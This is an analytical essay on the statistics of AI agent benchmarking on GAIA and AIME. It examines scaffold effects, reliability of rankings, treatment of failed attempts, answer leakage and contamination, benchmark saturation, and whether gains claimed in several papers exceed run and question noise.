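An advantage that comes from the scaffold is an error if the claim is about the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* measures the size of this effect on the 139 public questions of Levels 1 and 2. The study's author, Jason Starace, registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Five models each attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds, with extended reasoning switched off:

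- ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools;
- planner–actor–rater, in which the model plays three roles, and the rater can send an answer back for more work;
- planner–executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

These are the Level 2 results, with attempts that ended in a technical error counted as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor | Spread |
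|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 9.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points |

The study's headline figure is a 28-point spread for Opus, twice the spread in the table, because it excludes attempts that failed due to a fault in how Anthropic's interface reported certain web errors. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner–actor–rater attempts, and excluding them raises its accuracy in that scaffold to 83.7%. If those 43 attempts had finished, the spread could have been anywhere from 14 to 31 points. The fault mostly occurred in long attempts, after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from the model's context. The excluded attempts were therefore probably at harder-than-average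 questions, so 28 points is probably too high.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with an interactive browser instead of web search and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so they give the cleanest comparison. Between them, Opus's scores differ by only 4 points, but Gemini's differ by 11 and Haiku's by 20. All of Gemini's attempts finished, so unfinished attempts can't explain its gap. If Gemini's scores vary between runs as much as GPT-5's do on Level 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. An 11-point difference is well beyond that noise, though much smaller than the headline difference.

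GPT-5.5's results are less convincing. The study treats GPT-5.5's spread as borderline evidence because the confidence intervals narrowly exclude zero, but an interval for a spread will nearly always exclude zero, since a spread is the highest score minus the lowest and can't be negative. With the same run noise as before, three equally good scaffolds would show an average spread of 2.6 points on Level 2 and 3.1 on Level 1, where GPT-5.5's spread was 3.8.

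Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty attempts left out, the spreads for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points on Level 1, which fits the prediction. On Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Opus, the strongest of the three models, had the largest spread.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores higher. On GAIA Level 2, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 2.7 points with the planner–actor–rater scaffold but lost by 3.9 with planner–executor. These gaps are small, but as large as many published gains.

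### Is the system better, or the model?

The *GAIA Benchmark* page shows a more extreme reversal. In one scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort beats o4-mini at high effort by 64.2% to 54.5%. In the other, o4-mini wins by 55.8% to 35.8%. Each score comes from a single run, but run noise of 2 points cannot explain a shift of about 30 points in the gap between the models. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model.

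Hardy and colleagues estimated how much such interactions matter on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. Their statistical model treats the log-odds of success on an attempt as a sum of separate effects for the question, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The GAIA data cover 21 models, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model, and two scaffolds. The average estimates for GAIA are:

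| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Question | 28.0% |
| Scaffold | 19.4% |
| Question–model interaction | 10.2% |
| Model–scaffold interaction | 7.9% |
| Model | 4.2% |
| Question–scaffold interaction | 3.6% |
| Everything else, including run noise | 26.7% |

Reliability is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and error variances. It is 1 if a ranking contains no error and 0 if the ranking is all error. What counts as signal depends on the claim.

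Consider the claim "this system is better", where a system is one model in one scaffold. The signal is the variation due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, which is 4.2 + 19.4 + 7.9 = 31.5. The error is the variation that depends on the questions plus all remaining variation, averaged over 165 questions, which is (10.2 + 3.6 + 26.7)/165 = 0.25. The reliability is the signal divided by signal plus error, 31.5/31.75, or 0.99.

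For the claim that one model is better than another, only the variance between models, 4.2, counts as signal. If each model runs in one scaffold, the error is the full model–scaffold interaction, 7.9, plus (10.2 + 26.7)/165 = 0.22. The reliability is then 4.2/12.3, or 0.34. Scaffold differences that help every model equally don't count as error, because they don't change the order of the models.

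The published medians are close to these results:

| Claim | GAIA, 165 questions | GAIA, unlimited questions | Range over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system is better | 0.990 | approaches 1 | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| This model is better | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.148 to 0.841 |

Across the nine benchmarks, unlimited extra questions would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of a model ranking. Adding scaffolds would help much more. With the GAIA shares above, testing every model in two scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.34 to about 0.51, and using five would raise it to about 0.72.

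These figures are rough because they come from only two scaffolds. The scaffold's estimated share on GAIA ranges from 2% to 47%, depending on the statistical method. The low reliability of the model ranking is better supported. In four of the five methods, the interaction between model and scaffold is about twice as large as the model's own share, which limits reliability to about a third. The fifth method gives only a slightly higher limit. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, and it will be lower if they are similar.

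A system reliability of 0.99 describes all 34 systems in the GAIA data together, and a ranking can be reliable overall even when closely ranked systems are impossible to tell apart. Among the 35 GAIA runs that Srinivasan and Menzies compared, about a third of the pairs had no significant difference in accuracy.

Many agent papers also claim that their scaffold is better. Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of a scaffold ranking on GAIA at 0.579, but with only two scaffolds to rank, this is little more than a guess. The controlled comparison is more informative. Planner–actor–rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 with Haiku and Opus, but its advantage with Gemini and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error. A paper that tests a new scaffold with one model has evidence only about that combination. Showing that the scaffold itself is better requires testing it with several models, preferably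 from different companies.

### Failed attempts and time limits

How a study scores failed attempts can also change which agent comes out ahead. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 348 of the 6,255 attempts ended in a technical error, all of them with Claude models. Most came from the interface fault. Others exceeded the model's context limit, triggered a content filter or contained too many PDF pages. On Level 2 with planner–actor–rater, Gemini had no errors and scores 75.2% under either scoring rule. Opus scores 69.8% if errors count as wrong and 84.9% if they are left out.

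Counting attempts that end in errors as wrong answers makes sense for a claim about a product, because a customer whose request crashes gets no answer. For a claim about a model's ability, it penalises the model for a fault in someone else's software. But leaving those attempts out can favour an agent that crashes mainly on hard questions. The best solution is to fix the fault and repeat the failed attempts. Starace's software repeated attempts that ended in errors and never ones that produced wrong answers. However, none of the attempts counted under the interface fault had a repeat that ran without an error.

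Time limits are a less visible rule for counting failures. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any GAIA attempt longer than 120 seconds as wrong. In Starace's study, the average Level 2 attempt took 151 seconds with ReAct, 115 with planner–actor–rater and 93 with planner–executor. A 120-second limit would have stopped many of the ReAct attempts in every run. Such a limit is reasonable if speed is part of the claim, but a paper has to state it, because the score then depends on both accuracy and speed.

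### Marking and a changing web

Exact-match marking tends to err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while marking by a language model tends to err by accepting answers that are close but wrong. If a lenient marker accepts three wrong answers on GAIA in every run, the average score is 1.8 points too high, however many runs the evaluator includes. When comparing two agents, an evaluator can remove the difference between marking methods by marking both agents' stored answers with the same program.

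Dastidar re-marked all 803 stored GAIA attempts by the Leni agent with the official scorer, and the results matched all 218 grades already on record. This shows that the marking is repeatable, whereas a language model may grade the same answer differently a second time. It doesn't show that the reference answers are right, and anivenu's audit judged 27 of the public questions defective. Web pages also change, so two agents run in the same week face the same pages, but a score published two years earlier reflects older ones.

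Repeated runs also use the same prompt wording. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page compares agents' normal accuracy with their accuracy after the group rewords prompts, changes the structure of inputs or injects faults. Eight agents score between 0.70 and 0.94 for rewording, where 1 appears to mean no loss of accuracy. If these scores are ratios, an agent with 71.5% accuracy and a rewording score of 0.89 would fall to about 64%. For most of the eight agents, rewording lowered accuracy more than injected faults did, possibly because the models had seen the original wording in training.

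### Leaked answers on GAIA

Anyone can download the answers to GAIA's public questions, and an agent that searches the web may find them during a test. Dastidar searched Leni's 803 stored attempts for web addresses known to host GAIA material and found them in 25 attempts, covering 12 questions. In nearly all of these attempts, the address appeared only in a list of search results, and the agent had not opened the page.

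Seven of those attempts counted towards Leni's score of 75.2%, and all seven were correct. Treating them as failures would lower the score to 70.9%. Getting all seven right is weak evidence of cheating, since an agent with Leni's accuracy would answer seven out of seven typical questions correctly about 14% of the time. Dastidar calls 70.9% a conservative lower bound, but the search could find only addresses on its list and could not detect answers that the underlying models had learned in training.

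Benchmark questions can also enter training data by accident. Dastidar compared 30,104 messages from Leni's users with the questions in its evaluations and found two GAIA questions nearly word for word. Staff had typed them in while testing the product. Leni's maker says it excludes staff accounts from its training data.

A stronger check is to compare scores on the public and private questions. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that revises its own prompts, tools and other parts, along with a fixed version. These are the overall scores, with the fixed version's private score calculated from the relative gain reported in the paper.

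| Version | 165 public questions | 301 private questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 89.7% | 79.1% | 10.6 points |
| Self-revising | 93.3% | 89.0% | 4.3 points |

The fixed version's difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points from the choice of questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The self-revising version's difference has a standard error of 2.6 points and could be luck. Leaked answers may have raised the public scores, but so could tuning an agent on the public questions, which developers often do. The private questions could also be harder, though another agent in the same paper, DeSearch, did better on private Level 3 questions (61.2%) than on public ones (38.5%). Whatever the cause, the fixed version's public score is a poor guide to its accuracy on GAIA questions it hasn't seen.

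The defective questions are another reason to suspect that the self-revising version had already seen the reference answers. It missed only 11 public questions, so it must have matched the reference answer on at least 16 of the 27 that anivenu judged defective. A system that had seen the reference answers would match them even where they were wrong. However, the self-revising version may have found old versions of web pages, and anivenu may have been too strict.

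Starace argues indirectly against heavy memorisation on Level 1. Changing the scaffold affected accuracy, which it should barely do if models had mostly memorised the answers. This shows only that memorisation doesn't explain everything, because a model can remember some answers and still need a good scaffold for the rest. Testing the agents on the private questions would have been a much better check, and Starace planned to do this but did not.

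### Leaked problems on AIME

Old AIME problems and their solutions have been online for years, so models can learn them in training even if they cannot search the web during the test. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of this for AIME 2024. They avoid it by testing models on each new contest as soon as the organisers release it.

Testing on a new AIME contest rules out memorised answers only for models that already exist when the contest is held. A model released six months later may have trained on its problems. The cleanest comparison on AIME is therefore between two agents built on the same model, because both have access to any memorised answers. Memorisation can still hide a real gain, since a better scaffold can't raise the score on a problem that the model already answers correctly from memory.

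### When nearly every answer is right

Another problem with AIME is that the best models now solve almost all of it. Vals AI's *AIME* page, last updated in April 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 98.1%, and twelve models above 95%. The company has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. The best score on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page in November 2026 was 99.2%, equivalent to one wrong answer in 120 attempts. That page often doesn't record which scaffold or other software produced a score.

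Vals AI ran each model eight times on 60 problems, for 480 attempts per model. Gemini got 471 right, and the next two models got 465 each. Since each problem accounts for eight attempts, Gemini's lead of six is less than one problem, and its lead of 13 over the twelfth model is less than two. More runs would measure these gaps more precisely, but the ranking would still depend on a few problems.

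As accuracy approaches 100%, scores become less noisy, but agents also have less room to improve. On 30 new problems, a single-run score has a standard error of 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 3.1 at 97%. For a single-run comparison to be significant under McNemar's test, the new agent has to solve at least six problems that the old one missed. If the old agent already solves 25 of a contest's 30 problems, only five are left, so even a perfect score would not be a significant gain.

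For example, Zhang and colleagues' method for revising prompts and solutions raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from four to five correct answers out of 30. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 29 both before and after. The Grok result is almost no evidence about whether the method helps a strong model, because Grok could improve by only one problem.

GAIA also has little room left for improvement. On the official GAIA leaderboard, a June 2026 entry that combines several models scored 93.4% on the private questions, slightly above the human annotators' 92%. It scored 97.9% on Level 1 and 87.8% on Level 3, so most of the remaining room is on the harder levels. The leaderboard no longer accepts results on the public questions.

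In the public set, 27 questions (16%) are suspect. Once an agent scores above about 84%, further gains may come from matching faulty reference answers, which would not show that the agent has improved. Removing those questions for every agent would reduce this problem.

### What evaluators use now

Evaluators have responded by making new tests more often and by asking for more than a short final answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on evaluations meant to stay difficult for years.

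Dekoninck and colleagues have extended MathArena to written proofs, problems from recent research papers, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for top AIME entrants, so that test also leaves little room to show improvement. It scored 74% on research-level questions.

Top scores are getting close to 100% even on questions drawn from research. MathArena's set for June 2026 has 49 problems from new papers, and LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 first with 91.3%. New problems reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers, but with so few, the score depends more on which problems were included. As an estimate of accuracy on similar problems, 91.3% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if the evaluator runs the model many times.

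Meta has released Gaia2, a successor to GAIA for testing general assistants. According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, its tasks test whether an agent can search and carry out instructions, and whether it can cope with unclear instructions, changing conditions, deadlines and other agents. Events continue while the agent works, so a slow agent can fail. Gaia2 therefore explicitly includes time in what it measures, whereas on GAIA each evaluator chooses a time limit. When the leaderboard was published, no system was best on every type of task, and stronger reasoning often made agents too slow for urgent tasks.

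## Published gains examined again

An outside team has repeated the developers' AIME measurements for one group of small reasoning models. Most agent papers have not been checked this way, but they often include enough detail to compare a claimed gain with the noise.

### Ten runs each for published reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* re-tests models that developers made by training existing models further. Most were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The paper tests each model ten times on AIME 2024 and ten times on AIME 2025, using the same hardware and software for all models and settings tuned for each one.

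Nine of the models start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which learned from solutions written by a much larger DeepSeek model. All the re-tested models are small and answer without tools, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents' gains can be reproduced.

| Model | Runs behind the original score | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 64 | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
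| L1-Exact | not listed | 24.4% | −4.3 | 22.3% | 0.0 |
| L1-Max | not listed | 27.7% | −1.0 | 21.0% | −1.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 32 | 28.9% | +0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 32 | 31.3% | +2.6 | 22.7% | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 32 | 29.7% | +1.0 | 24.7% | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | 64 | 32.0% | +3.3 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 5 | 34.7% | +6.0 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 16 | 36.3% | +7.6 | 27.0% | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 16 | 37.0% | +8.3 | 30.3% | +8.0 |

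Variation between runs gives each gain a standard error of 1.8 to 2.9 points. Six of the nine variants show no significant gain on AIME 2024. These include the two L1 models, which were unlikely to gain because they were trained to give shorter answers. DeepScaleR's gain is 3.2 standard errors on AIME 2024 and 3.8 on AIME 2025.

The paper includes the originally claimed gain for only the three Open-RS models, whose developers reported improvements of "10–15%" on AIME and two other mathematics tests. That figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The re-test found gains of 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on AIME 2024. If the original scores really were averages of 32 runs, their standard error was only about 1 point, so random variation between runs can't explain a fall from 10 points to 1. The original evaluation also used the same framework as the re-test, so some other difference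 must be responsible, but the paper doesn't identify it.

The paper also reports no significant improvement for STILL-3, although the model's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. It is defensible to call that gain significant or not, depending on whether it is treated as a single comparison or as one of nine. A single comparison needs 1.96 standard errors, but testing nine variants against the same baseline should require about 2.8. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR meet the stricter threshold on AIME 2024, and STILL-3 narrowly misses it.

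The paper's opening figure is harder to defend. It shows the variants' improvements falling within the range of scores from single runs of the original model, and the caption says the methods do not significantly beat the original model. But the variants' scores are averages of ten runs, which vary much less than single runs. The caption also contradicts the paper's text, which calls DeepScaleR's improvement robust and significant.

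### Gains that shrank on AIME 2025

Several gains were smaller on the newer contest, and the paper takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning had fitted the models to older problems. The evidence for this is weak for individual variants of the DeepSeek model. STILL-3's gain was 4.3 points smaller on the newer contest and FastCuRL's was 2.9 points smaller, with standard errors of 3.5 and 2.9 points. FastCuRL still gained 4.7 points on the newer contest, which is 2.3 standard errors above zero.

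The case is much stronger for two methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero's fell from 7.3 points to 0.1. Run noise can't explain either drop. The base model solves only 8.7% of the 2025 problems, so a modest improvement may not have been enough to solve many more of them. However, Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning from a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, beat the instruction-tuned version of that model by 7.4 points on AIME 2024 and 8.4 on AIME 2025.

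Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger one, gave the largest gains. OpenThinker2 scored 40.7 points higher than the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 and 33.7 points higher on AIME 2025. The AIME 2024 gain would be 3.7 standard errors even if each model had taken a different AIME and taken it only once.

The evidence that DeepScaleR's gain extends to new problems is weaker. When the noise from the choice of questions is included, the standard error of the difference is about 5.2 points for one contest and 3.7 for the two together, so the average gain of 8.2 points is 2.2 standard errors. But another comparison in the same paper gives the AIME 2025 gain as 4.4 points instead of 8.0, which lowers the result to 1.7 standard errors.

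In the same comparison, DeepScaleR led the original model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when each model had ten attempts and needed just one correct answer. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Six papers on agents

Two of the six papers below report results on both AIME and GAIA. Zhang and colleagues tested their self-revising agent. *A2FM* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a 32-billion-parameter model that decides for each question whether to answer at once, reason at length or use tools. It sends every AIME question to its reasoning mode. The AIME scores in both papers come from reasoning without tools, so they are not evidence about tool use.

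The other four report GAIA:

- Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, run three teams of agents in parallel and let them share selected intermediate results.
- Feng and colleagues let a sub-agent ask for new tools or instructions in the middle of its work.
- Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents*, train a model called TraceR1 to predict several steps ahead before taking one.
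- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aime*, describe an agent framework from ByteDance that creates specialised agents as needed. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the mathematics contest.

| Paper and benchmark | Claimed gain | Questions | Runs | Voting | Interval | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2025, GPT-4o | 6.7% to 13.3% | 30 | 1, then 3 more | No | Standard deviation of 3 runs | Rerun |
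| Zhang and colleagues, GAIA | 89.7% to 93.3% public, 79.1% to 89.0% private | 165 and 301 | Not stated | Not mentioned | None | Own fixed version rerun, others copied |
| *A2FM*, AIME 2025 | 59.8% to 70.4% | 30 | 32 | No | None | Not marked as rerun |
| *A2FM*, GAIA | 58.3% to 60.7% | 103, text-only | 1 | No | None | Not marked as rerun |
| Fioresi and colleagues, GAIA | 47.9% to 49.1% and 24.8% to 30.4% | 165 | Not stated | A model merges three answers, in both systems | None | Rerun |
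| Feng and colleagues, GAIA | 63.6% to 71.5%, 76.4% to 78.2% and 75.2% to 77.6% | Scores fit 165 | Not in main text | Not mentioned | None in main text | Rerun |
| Liang and colleagues, GAIA | 31.5% to 40.2% | 446 stated | 3 for own model | No | None beside the scores | Mostly copied |
| *Aime*, GAIA | 71.5% to 77.6% | Not stated, scores fit 165 | Not stated | Not mentioned | None | Unclear |

None of the six papers gives a confidence interval with its GAIA scores. Some descriptions of the evaluations also don't match the reported results. *A2FM* describes its GAIA scores as single runs, but it reports 60.7%, and the closest scores possible in one run on 103 questions are 60.2% and 61.2%. Liang and colleagues say that GAIA has 446 tasks, but it has 466, and the scores they list for GPT-4.1 at each level are consistent with a test on the 165 public tasks.

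The way a paper describes a gain can make it look much larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues list a 100% gain for GPT-4o on AIME 2025, where the number of correct answers rose from two to four. They also print the counts and warn that relative gains on AIME mean little without them. Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.1% in their abstract, but this is a relative figure over three benchmarks, and most of it comes from Gaia2. On GAIA, their average gain is 4.0 points. *A2FM* claims a new record on AIME 2024 with 74.5%, against 74.3% for OpenAI's o1, a lead of about one-sixteenth of a problem.

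### Copied baselines

When a paper copies its baseline score from another source, the size of its reported gain depends on which score it copies. *Aime* reports 77.6%, against 71.5% for Langfun, an agent framework from Google. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Langfun has 79.4% on the public questions, which would put *Aime* 1.8 points behind. The two Langfun scores presumably come from different versions of the framework. *Aime* reports that all its agents use the same underlying model "where applicable", but not whether its team ran Langfun itself.

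Scores for plain models vary even more. GPT-4.1 scores 22.3% on GAIA in *A2FM* and 50.3% in the paper by Liang and colleagues. The question sets differ, but the 28-point gap probably also reflects which tools the model had.

TraceR1's gain of 8.7 points is far larger than run noise would explain. If the scores cover 165 questions and the baseline ran once, the standard error from run noise is about 2.3 points. The cause of the gain is harder to establish. Liang and colleagues took their baselines mainly from official reports. They trained TraceR1 from the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but their GAIA table lists the baseline only as Qwen3-VL-8B. If that is the ordinary version, some of the gain may come from the starting model rather than the training.

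A missing run count can also make it unclear whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs. *A2FM* leads AFM-Code, an earlier agent model, by 10.6 points on AIME 2025. A2FM's score is an average of 32 runs, but the number of runs behind AFM-Code's score is unknown. With a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the lead is 7 standard errors if AFM-Code's score also averages 32 runs, but 1.7 if it comes from one run.

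### Reasons for running once

None of the six papers gives a reason in its main text for the number of runs it used. Zhang and colleagues report that their GAIA experiments took about 49 model calls and 23 minutes per question and cost about $2,000 in total, but they don't say that this limited the number of runs. If that total covers both versions of the agent on all 466 questions, each attempt at a question cost about $2.15, and running both versions on the public questions a second time would have added about $700.

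Cost is a weaker excuse for limiting the number of runs on AIME. Their most expensive method with GPT-4o generates about 2,300 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, or about 70,000 per run, so forty runs would take fewer than 3 million tokens.

### An AIME claim

The GPT-4o result on AIME 2025 is a useful test case because Zhang and colleagues reran the baseline and published every count. In the baseline, GPT-4o answers each problem once. With the new method, called joint evolution, it can revise both its prompt and its solution up to twice, without seeing the correct answer.

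In *A Sober Look*, models that solve between 5% and 17% of an AIME contest have a median standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs. The calculation uses that figure as an estimate for both versions of GPT-4o, whose accuracy is similarly low.

The original claim is based on one run of each version, so run noise gives the 6.7-point gain a standard error of 3.3 × √2 = 4.7 points. The gain is therefore 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to rule out run noise as the explanation.

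Zhang and colleagues also ran each version three more times and again found an average gain of 6.7 points. Taken at face value, three runs reduce the standard error to 2.7 points, so the gain is 2.5 standard errors, just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Those runs don't look like independent measurements, so it's doubtful that they can be taken at face value. The baseline got 2, 1 and 3 problems right, and joint evolution got 4, 3 and 5. In both cases, the second run got one fewer right than the first, and the third got one more. The same pattern appears in 11 of the 15 rows of repeated results, which cover five methods on three benchmarks. Independent runs should produce it in about 3% of rows at most. For both versions and all three benchmarks, the first run also has the same count as the original single run, although the paper describes the two sets of evaluations as separate.

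Whether the gain holds for AIME-style problems in general also depends on question noise. By Wang's rule, at an average accuracy of 10%, the difference between two single runs has a variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 / 30 = 0.0030. Run noise accounts for 2 × 0.033² = 0.0022, and the remaining 0.0008 is question noise, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Adding run noise averaged over three runs raises the standard error to 3.9 points. The gain is then 1.7 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant even if the three runs were independent.

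The single-answer baseline is also weak, because joint evolution writes nearly eight times as many tokens. A simple reflection method that, like joint evolution, produces a first solution and two revisions averaged 10.0%. Joint evolution beat it by 3.3 points, or 1.2 standard errors counting only noise between runs.

The wider claim, that revising answers helps, has better support. Zhang and colleagues tried joint evolution on AIME 2025 with five different models, and the number of correct answers rose every time:

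| Model | One answer | Joint evolution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet | 22 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 28 |
| Total of 150 | 82 | 98 |

The average gain across the five models is 10.7 points. Even if every model had run noise of 4.8 points, the standard error of that average would be about 3 points, so the gain on these 30 problems is very unlikely to be luck. The evidence for a gain on new problems is borderline. Adding question noise of 4.7 points, as for the small models earlier, would make the gain 1.9 standard errors, though some of that noise probably cancels across the five models.

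### A GAIA claim that stands

The self-revising agent's gain on GAIA's private questions is the clearest in the table. Its score rose from 79.1% to 89.0%, or from 238 to 268 correct answers out of 301. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same arrangement of one planner and five specialist agents. They don't state the number of runs, so we assume one run of each version. We also assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others.

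There is no need to guess the run noise, because it has a ceiling, a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n for each version. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most

√((0.791 × 0.209 + 0.890 × 0.110) / 301) = 3.0 points

The gain of 10.0 points is at least 3.4 standard errors, so it survives run noise.

Question noise is also unlikely to explain the gain. The standard error for new questions is the same 3.0 points if sharing the questions cancels none of that noise. McNemar's test allows an even more pessimistic check. The fixed version missed 63 questions and the self-revising version missed 33. At worst, they missed none of the same questions, which would leave 63 that only the self-revising version got right and 33 that only the fixed version got right. Even that split gives p = 0.003. The two versions surely missed many of the same questions, which would make the evidence stronger.

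The same paper's public gain is much weaker, at six questions (from 148 correct to 154), or 3.6 points. If these agents are as consistent as GPT-5 with search (ICC 0.74), run noise gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and the gain passes at 2.3 standard errors. At the ceiling for run noise, the gain would be only 1.2 standard errors. The gain passes McNemar's test only if the self-revising version correctly answered every question that the fixed version did. If the self-revising version lost one question and gained seven, p = 0.070.

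Even the private gain shows only that this particular revised agent beat its fixed counterpart. An agent that rewrites its own tools could turn out differently the next time, and Zeng and colleagues found that this variation can be large. They also found that most of the gain from such methods often comes from matching the answer format the scorer expects. The revisions Zhang and colleagues describe include a prompt change partly about formatting, so it would be worth rerunning the fixed version with the same instruction.

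### The gains in between

Feng and colleagues report three gains, of which one is probably real and two can't be distinguished from noise. Running on DeepSeek-V3.2, their agent answered 13 more questions than the best competitor, a gain of 7.9 points. If each agent ran once with run noise of 2.0 points, that gain is 2.8 standard errors. Including question noise by Wang's rule raises the standard error to 3.6 points and reduces the gain to 2.2 standard errors, slightly below the 2.4 a strict reader would require because they tried three models. The gains with the other two models are three and four questions, both less than one standard error even when only run noise is counted.

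The comparison looks fair. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, directs the proposed agent, while the best competitor using DeepSeek-V3.2 is a single agent with no second model. But the same Gemini model also directs the next best competitor, which scores 63.0%, so the extra model doesn't explain the gain.

Fioresi and colleagues mainly aimed to save time, and sharing results between teams cut the average running time on GAIA by 22% with GPT-5.1 and 43% with Qwen3-32B. They also say that sharing consistently improved accuracy. With GPT-5.1, correct answers rose from 79 to 81, but the standard error from run noise is about five questions, so they can conclude only that accuracy didn't noticeably suffer.

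Their gain with Qwen3-32B, 5.6 points, is exactly 2.0 standard errors if each system ran once. But the paper contains more evidence than this, because Fioresi and colleagues repeated the comparison with different numbers of teams, apparently using the same model:

| Teams | Without sharing | With sharing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 28.5% | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 24.8% | 30.4% | 5.6 points |
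| 5 | 25.4% | 31.6% | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 22.4% | 29.1% | 6.7 points |

They present these results as a test of scale. But if the number of teams has little effect on the gain, the four rows also serve as four repeats of the same experiment. The average gain across the rows is 6.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points from run noise alone. Including question noise raises the standard error to about 2.4 points, which still leaves the average gain 2.5 standard errors above zero.
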